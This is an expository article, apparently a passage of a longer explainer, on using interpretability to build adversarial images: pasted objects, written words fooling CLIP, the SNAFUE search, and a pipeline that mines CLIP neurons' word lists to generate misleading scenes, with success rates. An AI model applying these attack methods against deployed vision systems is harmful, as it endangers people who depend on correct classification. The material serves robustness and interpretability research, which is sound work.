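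To make such an image, the attacker chooses a target class, lists the neurons with the largest weights to it, and reads their formulas. Most of the terms are clearly related to the class, such as water and foliage for "swimming hole". The attacker looks for an unrelated term and pastes a picture of that thing into a photograph of another scene. For the class "clean room", one of the contributing neurons also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

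Even with a large weight, the label changes only if the target's score overtakes that of the true class. The neuron moves the gap between the two scores by $(w_{c,n}-w_{t,n})\Delta$, where $t$ is the true class, so the gap stays the same if the neuron supports both classes equally. The pasted object also hides part of the original scene, and other neurons may cancel the effect of this one.

One of the best-known examples changes a color instead of adding an object. A neuron that supports "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. Making the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto". The formula explains why the score for "swimming hole" should fall, but it isn't enough to predict which class will score highest.

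Mu and Andreas also tested their altered images on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, three other networks trained on Places365. The blue water led to "grotto" in many of the networks, but the igloo did not have the same effect across them. They attribute the "grotto" error to biases in the training photographs and the igloo error to this particular ResNet-18.

They varied the size and position of the pasted picture in three examples. The igloo in the corridor worked quite reliably. A cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. Laundry machines pasted onto a forest path to produce "viaduct" sometimes produced a different wrong class, such as "aqueduct". If the pasted picture was too small, the original label generally remained. The averaging step would lead one to expect this, because a neuron with an activation of 16 over a sixteenth of the image and zero elsewhere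 averages only 1.

Mu and Andreas made a few crude examples by hand, which show that a neuron's formula can lead to a working attack, but they give no overall success rate. Software wrote the formulas, but a person had to pick out the unrelated term, choose a scene and edit the picture. The method also requires people to have labelled the relevant concepts in advance. The formula could not have included igloos if none had been labelled in the photographs.

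The same method produced misleading sentences for a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The network correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neutral", but the network predicted "contradiction". The single word "nobody" was enough to mislead the network because it usually appeared with "contradiction" in the training data.

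### Written words in the picture

Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI found another way to fool a classifier with visible content when they examined versions of CLIP built on ResNets. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), describes neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". The researchers classified 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic and 6% as uninterpretable. The polysemantic share is lower than the 31% in Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18, but the two groups used different criteria and different networks.

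If a written word activates the same neurons as the thing it names, an attacker can write the target class on the picture. Goh and colleagues credit the idea to Alec Radford, who noticed that CLIP was learning to read. Their colleague Chelsea Voss confirmed that these typographic attacks worked both in zero-shot classification and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's internal features. When the word "iPod" appeared eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten text often worked too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

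The igloo in the corridor relies on two unrelated concepts, ice and clean rooms, that happen to share a neuron in one network. The meerkat relies on two forms of a single concept, the written word "iPod" and an actual iPod. CLIP's training rewarded it for connecting them, because a photograph that contains a word often has a caption containing the same word. Even if every neuron in CLIP stood for exactly one concept, a neuron for iPods could still respond to the written name. The attacker also does not need to look inside the model, since the text to write is the name of the target class.

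The answer "iPod" is clearly wrong if the task is to name the animal or object shown, but less clearly wrong if the task is to find the picture's most likely caption. The same was true of the cat beside the elephant. The igloo example is a mistake on either task, because nothing in the altered corridor depicts or names a clean room.

Some typographic attacks fall in between. OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to both images of piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Dollar signs do not name a piggy bank, so the attack depends on the two sharing a neuron, but they are related through money, much as yachts and cars might be related through luxury. An attacker had to know about that association, whereas the "iPod" attack needed only the class name.

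A search through single neurons can also miss concepts that the model recognises. CLIP could often identify photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and suspected that the model stored this information in a direction or some more complex structure.

### Generated patches as a guide to what to paste

The methods based on neurons start from the target class and reveal things that raise its score in general, but an attacker may want to know what would turn one particular class into another. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) had a computer design a patch for a given pair of classes, then used the patch as a hint about which natural object to paste.

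They used BigGAN, a network that generates images. Optimising the pixels of a patch directly usually gives fine patterns that are hard for people to interpret. Casper and colleagues instead changed the generator's internal activations by $\delta$, so that the patch tended to contain recognisable shapes. They searched for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+R\Big].$$

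Here $A$ is the picture made by generating the patch, altering it by a random transformation $t$ such as blur or rotation, and inserting it into a random source photograph $x$ at a random location $l$. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier $f$ gives the target class a high probability, and the penalty $R$ discourages fine patterns. Since the attacker can't control $x$, $t$ or $l$, the patch has to work on many photographs.

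The patches designed to make the network, ResNet-50, label bees as flies contained coloured circles. These reminded the researchers of a traffic light, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. ResNet-50 had given the original photograph a 55% probability of being a bee. With the traffic light added, it gave "fly" a probability of 97%. From other patches, the researchers predicted that adding a blue object would change the network's label from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant", and it did.

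Pasting a natural object also tests whether the researchers have understood the generated patch. A patch might contain coloured circles but fool the network through a faint pattern that nobody noticed. A photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern, so its success in fooling the network is evidence that the circles matter. The test does not show where in the network traffic lights and flies are linked, because it does not examine individual neurons.

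Casper and colleagues compared this with an approach inspired by the activation atlas, in which they generated images that maximised the score of each class on its own. The images for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light, and the images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". Related classes share many features, so an image that maximises one class's score may not show how that class differs from a related one. The patches showed these differences because the search had used photographs of the source class.

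An ordinary picture has much less effect than an optimised patch. In a separate test with randomly chosen target classes, Casper and colleagues pasted resized photographs of the target class into other images, and the network gave the target a mean probability of only 0.24%. This result makes it more surprising when pasting in an unrelated object works, but it also suggests that most objects would fail. For nearly all their copy-paste attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches and showed the six source photographs, out of 50, on which the patch had raised the target's probability most. We therefore can't estimate from these examples how often the method works.

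A computer now found the visual hint for any chosen pair of classes, but a person still had to look at the generated patches, decide what natural object they resembled, find pictures of it and test them.

### Choosing the photographs automatically

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated these remaining steps. Their method, called SNAFUE, searches a large collection of photographs for ones that affect the network in the same way as the generated patches. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it works as follows:

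1. It generates 30 patches for a pair of classes and keeps the ten that fool the network best.
2. It runs these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network and records the activations in the last layer before the class scores.
3. It selects the 300 natural images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of any generated patch. It excludes images for which the network already ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers.
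4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random locations and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Comparing activations greatly reduces the number of tests. Pasting every natural image into all 50 photographs would require about 13 million tests for each pair of classes, while SNAFUE requires 15,000. When Casper and colleagues varied the settings, screening more natural images improved the attacks, but generating more patches hardly helped.

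SNAFUE's developers first repeated all nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from Carter and colleagues, three from the 2021 work with generated patches, and three from Hernandez and colleagues, who had used written descriptions of neurons. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked in all nine cases, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had chosen.

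They then ran the method on 5,000 pairs of similar classes, pairing each of ImageNet's thousand classes with the five that the network most often confused with it. They also tried 100 pairs of dissimilar classes, with an item of clothing as the source and a traffic-related object as the target. They chose these because clothing usually appears with people, and a vehicle's vision system that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could be dangerous. A patch's success rate is the share of source photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch.

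| | Similar classes | Clothing → traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches selected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row's criterion is easy to meet, because ten patches and 50 photographs give each pair 500 chances. The third row better shows how reliable the patches are. For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% of these reached a success rate of 50%. For similar classes, pictures of other things reached that rate about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target itself. Between clothing and traffic objects, natural patches almost never worked reliably, although the generated patches usually fooled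 the network on more than half of the photographs. Either the collection lacked suitable pictures, the search missed them, or natural objects can seldom make the network confuse such different classes.

Many of the successful patches had an obvious theme. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope made the network label it a carton, and pasting a young child into a picture of a bicycle built for two made the network label it a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. Other links, such as those between black-and-white birds and killer whales or between red or orange cars and fiddler crabs, were harder to explain this way, and the researchers attributed them to how the network represents images. They did not trace either kind of error to particular neurons.

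SNAFUE does not need a person during the search, but someone still has to say what the ten selected pictures have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too, by having one model caption each picture and ChatGPT summarise the captions, but people were clearly better at it. The summaries correctly identified cats and children. For the black-and-white birds, the summary included birds but not their colouring, and ChatGPT found no common theme in a set of pictures with parallel lines.

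A person also has to check that the attack is fair. To make the classifier mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter meant to exclude the target class had missed. In other cases the ten pictures had no visible theme, or shared so many elements that nobody could tell which one mattered. The search can also find only objects in its photo collection. Gandelsman and colleagues later avoided this limit by having a text-to-image model draw the whole scene.

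## How can a CLIP neuron's concepts be put into words?

An attacker who wants a text-to-image model to draw a misleading scene needs words for the things that push the classifier towards the wrong class. Mu and Andreas could work from the last layer of a ResNet-18, where each neuron has a fixed weight to every class. CLIP has no such weights, because several attention layers lie between most of its neurons and the output, and the classes are whatever names the user types in. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the direction in which each neuron pushes CLIP's output, then described that direction with words.

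### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers call the vectors that CLIP processes tokens. The tokens for the patches have the numbers 1 to $K$, and the class token has the number 0. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has the activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ on token $i$ of image $I$, and its fixed vector is $w^{l,n}$, it adds

$$e_i^{l,n}=p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$$

to that token. CLIP computes its output by multiplying the final class token by a matrix $P$, which moves it into the space shared with texts. The neuron's direct effect on the output is therefore $Pe_0^{l,n}$.

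This direct effect is almost the same for every image, so it does little to help CLIP tell a ship from a truck. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) tested this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* with mean-ablation, which replaces a contribution with its average over many images. Mean-ablating the direct effects of all neurons at once lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest of three CLIP models and by less than two points in the others. Most of the useful variation came directly from the last four attention layers.

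The indirect effect includes the neuron's influence through later layers. Researchers measure it by replacing the neuron's activation on each token with an average and rerunning the rest of the network. But later layers may make up for the loss, which is known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) observed this in a language model with seven billion parameters. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some layers of neurons that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less.

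Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several families of language models, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. They attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. Removing a contribution often makes a vector shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. CLIP also uses layer normalisation, so this part may well occur there too, though neither study tested CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues add that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so the others can stand in for any that is removed.

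### The second-order effect

Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured a neuron's effect along a route with exactly one intermediate step, which they call its second-order effect. The neuron adds its output to a token, a later attention layer carries that output to the class token, and $P$ maps the result into the shared space.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. For each image, head $h$ of layer $l'$ gives token $i$ an attention weight $a_i^{l',h}(I)$, and its weights over all tokens add up to 1. The head multiplies each token by a fixed matrix $W^{l',h}$ and by the attention weight. If $z_i$ is the token as it enters the layer, all the heads together add

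$$\sum_{h,\,i}a_i^{l',h}(I)\,W^{l',h}z_i$$

to the class token. Once the attention weights are known, this is a plain sum, so the part that comes from one neuron can be separated from the rest. Putting the neuron's contribution $e_i^{l,n}$ in place of $z_i$, adding up over all later layers and multiplying by $P$ gives the second-order effect:

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i}a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\Big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

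For each head, the first bracket is a number that depends on the image. It is large when the neuron is strongly active on a token that the head weights heavily. The second bracket is the neuron's fixed vector after the head has transformed it and $P$ has mapped it into the shared space, so it depends only on the model. This version of the formula leaves out layer normalisation, which the experiments included through additional terms.

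For example, suppose that a yacht covers one patch, where a neuron has an activation of 2, and that the neuron is inactive elsewhere. One later layer has two heads. Head A turns the neuron's vector into (0, 1) and gives the patch a weight of 0.5, while head B turns it into (1, 0) and gives the patch a weight of 0.1. The second-order effect is then

$$2\times 0.5\times(0,1)+2\times 0.1\times(1,0)=(0.2,\,1).$$

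If the weights in another picture are 0.2 for head A and 0.4 for head B, the same activation produces (0.8, 0.4), which points in a very different direction. So the formula alone does not guarantee that a neuron always changes the output in the same direction. If neither head gives the patch any weight, the yacht has no effect by this route, however active the neuron is.

### Ablation tests on ImageNet

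The main tests used ViT-B-32, an OpenAI version of CLIP with twelve layers. Gandelsman and colleagues calculated average effects from about 5,000 ImageNet training photographs, then mean-ablated all the neurons of one layer at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation photographs. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. They compared the two kinds of effect in layer 9:

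| Effect of the neurons in layer 9 | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Changing only the neurons' second-order contributions to the output lowered accuracy more than altering the neurons themselves, even though altering the neurons affects every later layer. In the second-order test, the researchers left the rest of the computation unchanged, so later layers could not compensate. In the indirect test, the later layers received the altered tokens, and accuracy was 22.7 points higher. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. The figures fit that explanation, but the test does not show which layers compensated or how.

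When an attacker adds an object to a picture, the neuron's activation changes, which can also change what later layers compute. The second-order effect measures the neuron's influence on the output through only one route, so it may not match the total change in the output.

Each neuron has a large second-order effect on only a few images. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with its average everywhere except on the images where it was largest, accuracy hardly changed. When they replaced it only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy dropped significantly. They conclude that each neuron matters for less than 2% of images. They found the same pattern on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. An arbitrary object will therefore probably leave a given neuron's effect close to its average, so an attacker's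 choice of object matters.

The biggest drop from ablating a single layer was smaller in ViT-L-14, a larger model trained on the public LAION collection of captioned images, and the effect was spread over more layers. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this model on a tenth of the validation photographs and found that the other properties still held. An attacker would probably have to search more of its layers to find equally strong effects.

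### One direction per neuron

A neuron is easiest to describe if it always pushes the output along the same line. To find that line, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images on which a neuron had its largest second-order effects and calculated the first principal component of those effects, which is the direction along which they vary most. With $r_n^l$ for this direction, they approximated the effect as

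$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l,$$

where $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect and $x_n^l(I)$ is a number that depends on the image. When they replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with this approximation, accuracy barely changed.

The direction $r_n^l$ plays the same role as the class weights in Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18. Its dot product with the encoded text "A photo of a dog" measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards "dog", and the same calculation works for any other class name.

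But in layer 9 this one direction explains only 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's effect. Accuracy may survive because the discarded parts cancel when thousands of neurons are added together, or because they don't help separate ImageNet's classes. Both explanations concern averages over ordinary photographs, so they give less reason to trust the approximation for an unusual picture whose label depends on a few neurons.

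*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025), a later study by one of the same researchers, suggests that the approximation also depends on the type of model. The study used a version of CLIP built on a ResNet, with a single attention layer at the end. Using one direction for each neuron in the last convolutional layer reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and even four directions per neuron recovered only 70.0%. Using a separate direction for each combination of a neuron and a head lost no accuracy. The formula predicts this, because everything a neuron contributes through one head lies along a single fixed direction.

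Treating the heads separately can also split a neuron's concept into narrower ones. One neuron in the ResNet model had its largest effects on pictures of butterflies, but its effects through one head were largest on clothing with butterflies on it. Some neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic, though many were less so than whole neurons.

### Turning a direction into words

Since $r_n^l$ lies in the space that CLIP uses for texts, it can be written approximately as a weighted sum of text vectors:

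$$r_n^l\approx\sum_{j=1}^{M}\gamma_j^{l,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j).$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_M$ is a large pool of words or phrases, and all but $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j^{l,n}$ are zero, which makes this a sparse decomposition. Trying every set of $m$ texts would take far too long, so Gandelsman and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one text at a time. At each step it picks the text that best matches the part of the direction not yet explained, whether the match is positive or negative. It then recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far and updates the unexplained part.

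In the invented example of the cat and the elephant, the neuron's direction was (0, 1), and the texts were "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.6, 0.8) and "elephant" at (−0.6, 0.8). "Dog" and "elephant" match the direction equally well, so suppose the algorithm starts with "dog", at a weight of 0.8. This leaves (−0.48, 0.36) unexplained, which "elephant" matches best. The algorithm then recalculates both weights as 0.625, and together the two words reproduce the direction exactly.

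If the pool does not contain "elephant", the algorithm again starts with "dog" but has to use "cat" for the rest, giving 1.25 × "dog" − 0.75 × "cat", which also equals (0, 1). The neuron's direction is at a right angle to "cat" and has no effect on that word's dot product, but the minus sign makes it look as if the neuron lowers it. The words and their signs therefore depend partly on which other words are in the pool.

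Gandelsman and colleagues tried three pools of texts. Two contained the 10,000 and the 30,000 most common English words. For the third, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 40 characteristics of images of each ImageNet class, without naming the class, and obtained about 28,000 different descriptions. They varied the number of texts per neuron from 4 to 128 and tested each decomposition by using it in place of $r_n^l$ for all the neurons in layer 9. With 128 texts, accuracy came close to that of the original model. Descriptions worked better than single words when each neuron had few texts, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts increased.

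This test shows that the lists preserve the information CLIP needs to classify ImageNet photographs, but it is weaker evidence that each list gives a neuron's meaning. The shared space of ViT-B-32 has 512 dimensions, and an algorithm that can choose any 128 of 30,000 words has a lot of freedom to approximate a direction, even a meaningless one. Gandelsman and colleagues did not run the same test on random directions. Accuracy can also stay high when the approximation is poor in other ways. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) decomposed CLIP's image vectors into words and closely matched its classification accuracy, although the approximations had low cosine similarity to the original vectors.

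### Reading the lists

The table shows texts from the top four in each list for four neurons in layer 9, with the signs of their weights. Each full list contains 128 texts.

| Neuron | Common words | Examples from the image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | + snowy, + frost, + closings, + advent | + falling snowflakes, − a bucket on a construction site |
| 974 | + runners, + races, − dolphin, + expiration | − a race, − a running dog, + a hammerhead shark |
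| 2002 | − genres, + governance, + gravel, + conserve | + a train yard, − snow-covered rooftops |
| 2914 | + motorhome, + yacht, + cirrus, + cabriolet | + a stretch limousine, + a pinstriped suit |

Neuron 2914 is the most useful of these to an attacker. Its weights are all positive, and a yacht, a limousine and a cabriolet are easy to draw. "Cirrus" is less clear because it could mean a cloud or a make of light aircraft. Only the aircraft fits well with the other vehicles.

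In the list for neuron 4, "snowy" and "frost" are obvious matches for snow. "Closings" and "advent" probably appear because schools close when it snows and Advent falls in December, but neither word names something that would activate a snow detector. A list of 128 words will contain many such loose associations. Bhalla and colleagues cite research that found people understand explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts.

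Negative weights are harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues point out that most concepts have no natural opposite, so it is unclear what a negative "tiger" would be. Even opposites such as "day" and "night" do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. They also found that CLIP's text vectors all lie within a cone and so share a large component. This component builds up when many positively weighted words are added together, and the algorithm can cancel it by giving other words negative weights. A negatively weighted word may then be only a correction, as "cat" was in the invented example. Bhalla and colleagues avoided both problems by subtracting the average vector first and allowing only positive weights.

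The two lists for neuron 974 have opposite signs. In the list of common words, races are positive and a sea animal is negative, while in the list of descriptions the signs are reversed. One possible reason is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If $r$ is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, so is $-r$, and switching between them reverses the sign of every weight in the list. The sign of a single word's weight is therefore not enough to tell whether the active neuron pushes towards that concept or away from it.

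Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) changed the algorithm to produce more readable lists. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they argue that choosing words only to reduce the error can result in a jumble of unrelated concepts. For CLIP's attention heads, they allow only positive weights and favor words similar to those already chosen. One direction is then described as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". This makes a better label, but favoring similar words could remove the unrelated concepts sharing a neuron that an attacker wants to find.

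### Do the words match what activates the neuron?

The lists describe a neuron's output, meaning the texts it pushes CLIP's image vector towards. An attacker also needs to know its input, meaning the objects that activate it. CLIP's training gives some reason to expect the two to match, since pushing the output towards "yacht" helps CLIP most when the picture contains a yacht. But a neuron could also push towards "yacht" whenever it detects open water.

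Gandelsman and colleagues checked the descriptions by taking a tenth of the ImageNet validation set and looking at the images on which individual neurons had their largest second-order effects. They report that the words match the objects in the top ten images for the neurons they present. In the top 50 images, they began to see concepts that were missing from the four strongest descriptions. The check covers eight neurons, and the researchers judged the matches themselves with the word lists in view. The study of random directions in BERT showed that people easily find a theme in a set of top examples.

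In Bu and Gandelsman's ResNet model, a neuron's strongest words did not always match its top images. The strongest words for the butterfly neuron were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". But for a neuron whose top images showed routers, the strongest words were "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond", and "alfa" had a negative weight. "Routers" became the strongest word only when Bu and Gandelsman considered the neuron's path through one head.

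Gandelsman and colleagues also used the neurons' word lists to describe images. They selected the layer-9 neurons with unusually large effects on the image, multiplied the word weights in each neuron's list by the size of that neuron's effect, and added up the results. In their examples, between 29 and 59 neurons met the threshold, and the top words related to the objects in the picture and where they were. The highest-scoring word usually came from the lists of only one or two neurons. This suggests that a single neuron's list can contain a word that fits the picture well, which the attack requires.

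In a further experiment, the researchers chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched a given class name, averaged their activations on each patch, and used the result to separate the object from its background. They labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for their earlier method based on attention heads. Neurons that push towards a class name thus tend to be active where an object of that class appears. Part of this accuracy comes from finding the main object, whatever its class, because a map of CLIP's raw attention reached 69.6% without using the class name. The experiment also averages over many neurons and uses their directions without the word lists, so it can't confirm that any one neuron's list is accurate.

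The second-order effect also leaves out some of what a neuron does. Attention weights depend on the contents of the tokens, so a neuron that writes to a token can change how much weight later heads give it. The formula uses the weights from the finished computation, so it does not count this influence. It also ignores interactions between neurons, such as one neuron keeping another from becoming active. If an elephant draws attention away from the cat in a picture, CLIP's output changes in a way that cannot be predicted from any single neuron's word list.

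## How are the images generated at scale, and how often do they fool CLIP?

Once each neuron has a list of words, an attacker can search the lists for things that push CLIP towards a chosen wrong class. Gandelsman and colleagues automated both this search and the image generation. Their pipeline takes the names of two classes, finds the neurons that most affect the choice between them, and collects words from those neurons' lists that favour the target class. A language model then writes descriptions of scenes that contain the true class and some of these words, and a text-to-image model draws the scenes. CLIP classifies the pictures only at the end, so the pipeline never adjusts a picture based on CLIP's output.

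### Choosing the neurons and the words

When CLIP chooses between two classes, its answer depends on a single direction, the difference between the two class texts:

$$v=M_{\text{text}}(\text{target})-M_{\text{text}}(\text{true}).$$

If both text vectors have length 1, CLIP chooses the target class whenever the dot product of the image vector with $v$ is positive. In the invented cat and elephant example, "cat" was at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.6, 0.8), so $v$ is (−0.4, 0.8). The picture of the cat alone was at (4, 1), which gives a dot product of −0.8 and the label "cat". Adding the elephant moved the picture to (4, 3), which gives 0.8 and the label "dog".

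Gandelsman and colleagues call the classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ but swap the symbols in places, including a sentence about generating the images and another about what can go wrong. Here, $c_1$ is the true class and $c_2$ is the target, which is consistent with their formula for $v$, their instructions to the language model and their results.

The pipeline next takes the dot product of $v$ with each neuron's direction $r_n$. From layers 8 to 10, where neurons have the largest second-order effects, it keeps the 100 neurons for which this value is furthest from zero, in either direction. That is about 1% of the neurons in those layers. Each word $j$ then gets a contribution score,

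$$w_j=\sum_{n\in\mathcal N}\gamma_j^{n}\,\langle v,r_n\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of 100 neurons and $\gamma_j^{n}$ is the word's weight in the list of neuron $n$.

As an invented example, suppose two neurons have dot products of 0.30 and −0.20 with $v$, and a word has weights of 0.5 and −0.1 in their lists. Its score is 0.30 × 0.5 + (−0.20) × (−0.1) = 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The second term is positive because the second neuron's direction points away from both the target and the word. A word with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 would score only 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03, because the second term would nearly cancel the first.

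The arbitrary sign of a neuron's direction does not affect the score, because reversing it changes the sign of both numbers in each product.

The score may not predict the effect of adding a real object to a picture. Suppose that adding a yacht changes the strength of neuron $n$'s effect by $\Delta_n$. The image vector then moves by $\sum_n\Delta_n r_n$, and its dot product with $v$ changes by $\sum_n\Delta_n\langle v,r_n\rangle$. This change is proportional to the score of "yacht" only if each $\Delta_n$ is proportional to the weight of "yacht" in that neuron's list. But the lists describe the neurons' outputs, not what activates them, so the $\Delta_n$ may not follow those weights. The score also ignores neurons outside the chosen 100, some of which may change the dot product in the opposite direction.

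Words for the target class score well. In the cat and elephant example, the neuron's list gave "dog" and "elephant" a weight of 0.625 each, and the neuron's dot product with $v$ is 0.8, so both words score 0.5. The pipeline therefore uses a separate language model to measure how close each word is in meaning to the target, and removes synonyms. Here that would remove "dog" and leave "elephant". If "elephant" had not been in the pool, the attacker would have had no usable word. Gandelsman and colleagues made such gaps less likely by drawing on the 30,000 most common English words. They passed the 25 words with the highest scores to the next stage.

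### From words to pictures

LLaMA3, a language model from Meta, receives the 25 words and a request for 50 short image descriptions. Each description must name the true class but not the target class or anything too similar to it. LLaMA3 should use as many of the listed words as possible, especially objects and animals, and add almost no others. It may name people and places only if they are famous and visually distinctive. It must turn places into things an artist could draw. For Paris, the instructions suggest the Eiffel Tower or a sign with the city's name.

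CLIP reads words in pictures, as the meerkat labelled "iPod" showed, so a listed word written on a suggested sign could mislead it, instead of the object that the word names. The instructions exclude the target's own name but allow signs with other words that CLIP may associate with the target. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how many of the successful pictures contained writing.

They removed descriptions that included "the class name", which must mean the target's name, since every description was supposed to contain the true class's name. They then picked ten descriptions at random and used DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model from Stability AI, to generate ten images from each, for a total of 100 images per run. Finally, they looked through the images and removed any that lacked the true class or showed the target.

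Most of the work is done only once for each CLIP model, because the neurons' directions and word lists don't depend on the classes. Attacking a new pair of classes requires only new scores, descriptions and pictures. The method involves no training or optimisation, and a single A100 graphics processor was enough for all the paper's experiments. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the directions.

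The researchers have also released their code, which accepts any two class names. The instructions, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, include an example for "vacuum cleaner" and "cat" that uses only neurons from layer 9 and collects 50 words. The developers note that they used other settings in the paper, so running the example unchanged does not repeat the published experiment.

### Success rates

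Gandelsman and colleagues tested the pipeline on ViT-B-32 with five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, using only the class names, not its photographs. For each pair they made 100 images, and they repeated the experiment three times. They compared the results with three baselines that follow the same steps but get their words differently.

The first baseline uses 100 random neurons to measure how often CLIP makes the desired mistake when a generated scene merely contains many extra objects. The second uses neuron directions and word lists calculated from the neurons' indirect effects, which include self-repair by later layers. The third doesn't use neurons and instead uses the words whose text vectors are most similar to $v$.

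The neurons can yield words that the third baseline misses, as an invented example shows. Let $v$ point along (1, 0), and let a neuron write in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its list contains one word at (1, 0) with a weight of 0.6 and another at (0, 1) with a weight of 0.8. The second word is at a right angle to $v$, so its similarity to $v$ is zero, but its contribution score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 because it shares a neuron with a word that favours the target. If CLIP gave a picture of what the second word names exactly the same vector as the word, the picture would not favour the target either, because other neurons would have cancelled this neuron's contribution towards the target. The attack relies on pictures for which they do not cancel it completely.

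The table gives the average number of images per 100 that CLIP assigned to the target class, with the standard deviation across runs.

| True class → target class | Second-order effect | Random neurons | Indirect effect | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 3.7 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 2.9 |
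| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 0.9 |
| Mean of the five tasks | 9.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The pipeline based on second-order effects had the highest average in all five tasks. If the four methods were equally good and the tasks independent, a given method would come first in all five about once in a thousand times. The clearest case is ship → truck, where about 17 of the pipeline's 300 images fooled CLIP and none of the 900 images from the three baselines did.

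The low rate for random neurons shows that CLIP seldom makes these mistakes just because a scene is crowded or oddly drawn, so the choice of words matters. The gap between the pipeline and the similar-words baseline suggests that looking inside the network helps to find the right words, although it is small for bird → frog. The indirect effects may do worse because one direction captures much less of them, so the word lists leave out more of what each neuron does.

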